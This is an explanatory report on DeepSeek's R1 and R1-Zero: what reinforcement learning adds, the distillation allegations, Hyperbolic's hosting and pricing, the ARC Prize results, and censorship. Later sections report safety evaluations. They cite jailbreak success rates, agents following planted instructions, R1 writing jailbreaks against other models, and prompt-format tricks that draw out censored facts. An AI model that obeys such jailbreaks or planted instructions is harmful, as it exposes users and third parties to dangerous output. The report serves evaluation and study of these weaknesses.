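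Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, split the gains of 20 publicly released models into three parts: finishing before the token limit, answering correctly more often when they finished, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed only about five. When the token limit was tight, most of the gain came from finishing. On the problems where the trained models had gained most under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

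Yang's 20 models all started from models that could already reason at length, many of them distilled from R1. The results therefore measure the gain from another round of reinforcement learning, which may be smaller than the gain for V3's base model. Yue and colleagues did study raw base models, but their main tests used none larger than 32 billion parameters. Neither study compares R1-Zero with V3's base model over hundreds of attempts, which would be the most direct test of Jin's claim.

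Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that users want one good answer. A model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right. By that standard, raising an AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% is a large improvement in ability, whatever was latent in the base model. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k does not measure practical usefulness.

A second reply questions the idea of an ability that is "already in" the base model. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, a feasible number in practice. The boundary is less clear for harder problems. Success on easier problems could make certain steps more common, and those steps could help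 the model solve a problem that was previously hopeless. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on suitably ordered problems can take a model beyond its base. Yang also notes an earlier report that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

Both sides can accept the limit that follows from GRPO's formula. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that methods of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that, in a controlled setting, a model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number before training, and it held across model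 sizes and variants of GRPO. Reinforcement learning can thus make a rare success routine, but the first successes have to come from pre-training, easier problems or a great many attempts.

It is therefore fair to say that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to reason, if "teach" means making a model reliably do what it previously did only occasionally. There is much weaker evidence that the training produced reasoning the base model lacked entirely.

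### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be partly a product of distillation, and Jin's account of how it learned would be wrong. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the question came up again when Nature had the R1 paper reviewed. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web text, including any AI-generated text there.

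The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the paper, says that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders cannot verify this without access to the data.

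V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced o1, so it could not have contained o1's answers, which makes one version of the accusation unlikely. The data could have contained answers from older models such as GPT-4, which sometimes explained their steps but were far weaker than o1 at competition mathematics.

DeepSeek also ran a control experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore worked on a model that had not been trained on o1's reasoning, although its scores were far below R1's.

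Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but he thought replications by other laboratories showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

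Replications that show copying was unnecessary still cannot establish what was in DeepSeek's data. The company's answer to the referees also covered only reasoning examples. About 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning samples dealt with other tasks, such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took some of them from V3's fine-tuning set. If OpenAI's models had written some of these samples, that would matter more for OpenAI's complaint than for Jin's argument, because R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning.

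## What did Hyperbolic's hosting of R1 and R1-Zero add, and was R1-Zero uncensored?

Jin's post of 22 January 2025, which dubrado copied, was partly an advertisement. In it, Jin made a claim about censorship, promised to support open models, and gave Hyperbolic's price for R1 and R1-Zero, $2 per million tokens. His company sold both models, so he had a financial reason to make R1-Zero sound attractive.

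### What Hyperbolic sold

DeepSeek (2025) charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, or $0.14 for input its servers had recently processed, and $2.19 per million output tokens. Jin quoted a single price of $2 per million tokens. If that covered both input and output, Hyperbolic was cheaper only when the output was more than about 7.6 times as long as the input. A 500-token mathematics problem that took 10,000 tokens to solve would have cost 2.1 cents at Hyperbolic and 2.2 cents at DeepSeek. Summarizing a 50,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would have cost 10.4 cents and 3.2 cents, respectively. Hyperbolic advertised savings of "up to 75%" without naming a competitor, but at a flat $2 it would have been at most 9% cheaper than DeepSeek's standard rates.

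R1-Zero was less widely available than R1, and few people could run a model of its size themselves. For R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, Hyperbolic recommended 10 to 20 H100s, which cost $10 to $20 an hour at its own rental price. A researcher paying by the token could ask R1-Zero a few hundred questions for several dollars.

Hyperbolic claimed that its monthly active users grew by nearly 300% from December to January, users of its inference service by more than 140%, and tokens processed by more than 30%. It gave no absolute numbers, and R1 came out only on 20 January. If these figures are right, the average inference user processed little more than half as many tokens in January as in December. Many of the new users probably tried a model only briefly.

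Hyperbolic kept using DeepSeek's fame to sell GPU rental. In its R1-0528 announcement, the company contrasted R1's training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million, with the "hundreds of millions" spent on comparable systems. That figure was actually for V3, and Hyperbolic's own blog had criticized this kind of comparison. The company also said DeepSeek could have halved its costs by training with Hyperbolic.

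### The ARC Prize test

The clearest evidence that the hosting was useful is ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), published nine days after the models' release. ARC Prize is a foundation that promotes ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and apply it to a new grid. The foundation thanked "Yuchen from Hyperbolic Labs" and two people at Baseten, another inference provider, for hosting R1-Zero. It said that hardly any providers offered the model and that its availability was important for research.

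| Model | Score | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, scored 5%. The costs for both DeepSeek models come to about $10 per million tokens, five times Jin's advertised price of $2, and ARC Prize did not explain the rate. At Jin's price, a puzzle would have cost about two cents with R1-Zero and one cent with R1.

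R1 beat R1-Zero by less than two points, so supervised examples made little difference on this test. ARC Prize concluded that a model can learn to reason accurately and legibly without such examples in fields where software can check the answers. It also suggested that R1-Zero's training could create its own language for working on a task. The testers based the claim about legibility on their own reading. They saw almost none of the incoherence that DeepSeek had reported, perhaps because the puzzles resemble the mathematics and code that R1-Zero trained on.

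The foundation still thought supervised fine-tuning was necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. One puzzle benchmark cannot show that, but DeepSeek's own results support it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general writing and question answering, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%, according to the R1 paper. Reinforcement learning also contributed to that gain, since R1 scored 62.1% before its final round. ARC Prize also suggested that R1-Zero was the prototype of a training method with "zero human bottlenecks", but a score of 14% is weak evidence for that.

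### Why R1-Zero might answer questions about China

Jin wrote that R1-Zero would answer sensitive questions about China directly because DeepSeek had trained it "purely with RL, without supervised fine-tuning". This is plausible, because developers usually teach a model to refuse only after pre-training, through example refusals or scores that penalize unwelcome answers. R1-Zero's scores came only from mathematics, programming and logic, so this training did not reward it for avoiding politics. R1, by contrast, could have learned to refuse from part of V3's fine-tuning data and from a safety scorer that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

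R1-Zero skipped the safety scorer as well as the supervised fine-tuning, so Jin's explanation is incomplete even if his observation was right. A model that doesn't refuse a question can also still repeat the official line. V3's pre-training data was mostly Chinese and English, and any official accounts in it would have influenced R1-Zero too.

Jin gave no examples of his questions or of R1-Zero's answers. There appears to be no published test of R1-Zero on Chinese politics, and the main studies of DeepSeek's censorship cover other models. His claim is therefore one user's impression, with indirect support from research on R1.

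In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. Nearly 90% came from Reddit and Twitter. When R1 censored a prompt, it answered without reasoning first. About 97% of these answers were stock statements favorable to China, and the rest were plain refusals. R1 behaved this way even when people ran the weights on their own machines.

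V3 censored about 13% of the same prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored, which exaggerates the gap between the two models. Even so, V3 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so that stage does not always lead to the same amount of censorship.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, provided better evidence on this point by using supervised fine-tuning to remove R1's censorship. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity found 40,000 prompts about them, wrote factual answers with chains of thought, and trained R1 on them. On 1,000 test prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% and V3 about 73%. The retrained model, R1 1776, censored none, and its AIME 2024 score fell by only about one point. The effect of supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on what the examples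 contain. However, Perplexity's perfect score came from its own test, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager and colleagues, found that refusals persisted in supposedly decensored models.

More recent work gives Jin's explanation some support. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested several Chinese models on 90 questions about censored subjects. R1-0528 scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Its score rose sharply when the researchers dropped the usual chat format and had it continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gave the approved answer and an "Unbiased AI" replied. Putting 16 unrelated factual questions and answers before the sensitive question worked about as well. The model therefore contained many of the suppressed facts, and its censorship depended heavily on the chat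 setting in which developers train refusals. R1-Zero had no such political training. The 90 questions were unusually hard, though, because the researchers had picked those that another Chinese model, Qwen3, answered worst.

Rager and Bau (2025) had reached a similar result in *Auditing AI Bias* days after R1's release. They inserted "I know this" at the start of R1's reasoning about the Tiananmen Square protests, and the model then described the demonstrations, martial law and the killings.

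### Why early reports conflicted

Hyperbolic made a broader claim in its own article on R1's censorship than Jin did in his post. It reported that the restrictions disappeared when people ran R1 themselves, and suggested that DeepSeek might apply them in its app rather than in the model.

DeepSeek did filter its service. According to the R1 paper, the software checks each question against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. V3's instructions require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's paid interface also rejected some prompts with the error "Content Exists Risk". It found a second kind of censorship, in which R1 omitted from its answers things it had mentioned in its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues' results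 show that running the weights elsewhere removes the filter but not the censorship R1 learned in training.

Many people who thought they were running R1 at home were running a distilled model, which probably explains some of the confusion. Fortune tried the eight-billion-parameter version on a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Casademunt and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1 produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself. But distilled models still had some of the problem. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) found propaganda techniques in the app, on Hugging Face's servers and in a small model on the researchers' own computers.

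The language of the question also matters. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) used data from SpeechMap, a nonprofit that had asked several models 50 sensitive questions about China. When asked in Chinese, V3 fully answered 52% of them, R1 30% and R1-0528 only 2%, although R1-0528 remained fairly open in English. But in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 failed all ten questions about Taiwan in both languages. Jin did not say which language he had used.

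### Fewer refusals, more harmful answers

If Jin's explanation is right, R1-Zero should also have had little training to refuse requests for malware or weapons. DeepSeek did not test R1-Zero in its safety report, but it compared the R1 weights alone with its filtered service. The 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covered subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. DeepSeek then combined them with jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

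| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 was only slightly less safe than GPT-4o on direct questions, but it had almost no defense against jailbreaks. The filter kept the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks low mostly by rejecting 87.3% of the requests. DeepSeek advised other companies hosting R1 to add a similar filter. Removing DeepSeek's filter removes its political rule, but also its protection against dangerous requests, unless the new host supplies its own. Hyperbolic's launch article advertised privacy, speed and price without mentioning a filter.

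*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3. R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models.

The US government published its results on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions when they ran on R1-0528 as when they ran on the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

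The evaluation was political as well as technical. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the models from local weights. They could not have done this with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are closed, so part of the comparison was between DeepSeek models without extra safeguards and American services that may have had them. But DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for the original R1 makes the 94% believable.

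### Where the data goes

Hyperbolic had a stronger case on privacy. It pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy let the company collect prompts, IP addresses, device details and keystroke patterns, and store personal information in China. Model weights are just numbers and cannot send a prompt back to their developer, so customers could use R1 through Hyperbolic without giving DeepSeek any data.

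The customer had to trust Hyperbolic instead. The company promised never to store prompts or answers, but it also described its GPUs as "globally distributed" and did not promise that they were in the United States. On a decentralized network, the customer also depends on the owners of those machines. Changing the host does not change what the model learned, so R1 gives the same slanted answer about Taiwan on an American server as on a Chinese one.

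### How open was R1?

ARC Prize called R1 and R1-Zero "(nearly)" open source because DeepSeek had not published a way to reproduce the weights from scratch. Researchers could apply DeepSeek's published method to other models, as TinyZero did, but they could not rebuild R1 without the training data and full code.

In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, DeepSeek earned only 4 of the first 15 points, which cover disclosure of where training data comes from and how developers process it. It got credit for explaining its use of AI-generated data and the general purpose of its filtering. It got none for naming its main public datasets, its web crawler or its licensed sources, or for describing the pay and conditions of the people who produced data. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and received no reply.

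Rager and Bau praised DeepSeek for releasing weights that let them examine R1's behavior. But without the fine-tuning examples and the labeled safety data, nobody outside the company can determine which of them caused R1 to avoid discussing Tiananmen.

Other developers could still build on the published designs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. TMTPost's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* ("Using DeepSeek's architecture, American large models start copying China's homework") quotes the company as saying that Inkling's mixture of experts largely follows V3's. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion for each token, and adopts DeepSeek's method of balancing work among experts. Thinking Machines also began its post-training with data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from China's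 Moonshot AI.

Copying V3's design required only a good technical description, so DeepSeek's reports contributed more to Inkling than the weights that Hyperbolic hosted. TMTPost cautions that the choice of V3's design does not prove DeepSeek's technology better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's leading designs were secret and Murati could not legally have taken them with her.

American businesses have also adopted Chinese open models in large numbers. TMTPost cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese models handled an average of 4.5% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and more than 30% every week from February 2026. Those figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, and many of the tokens went to models from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors.
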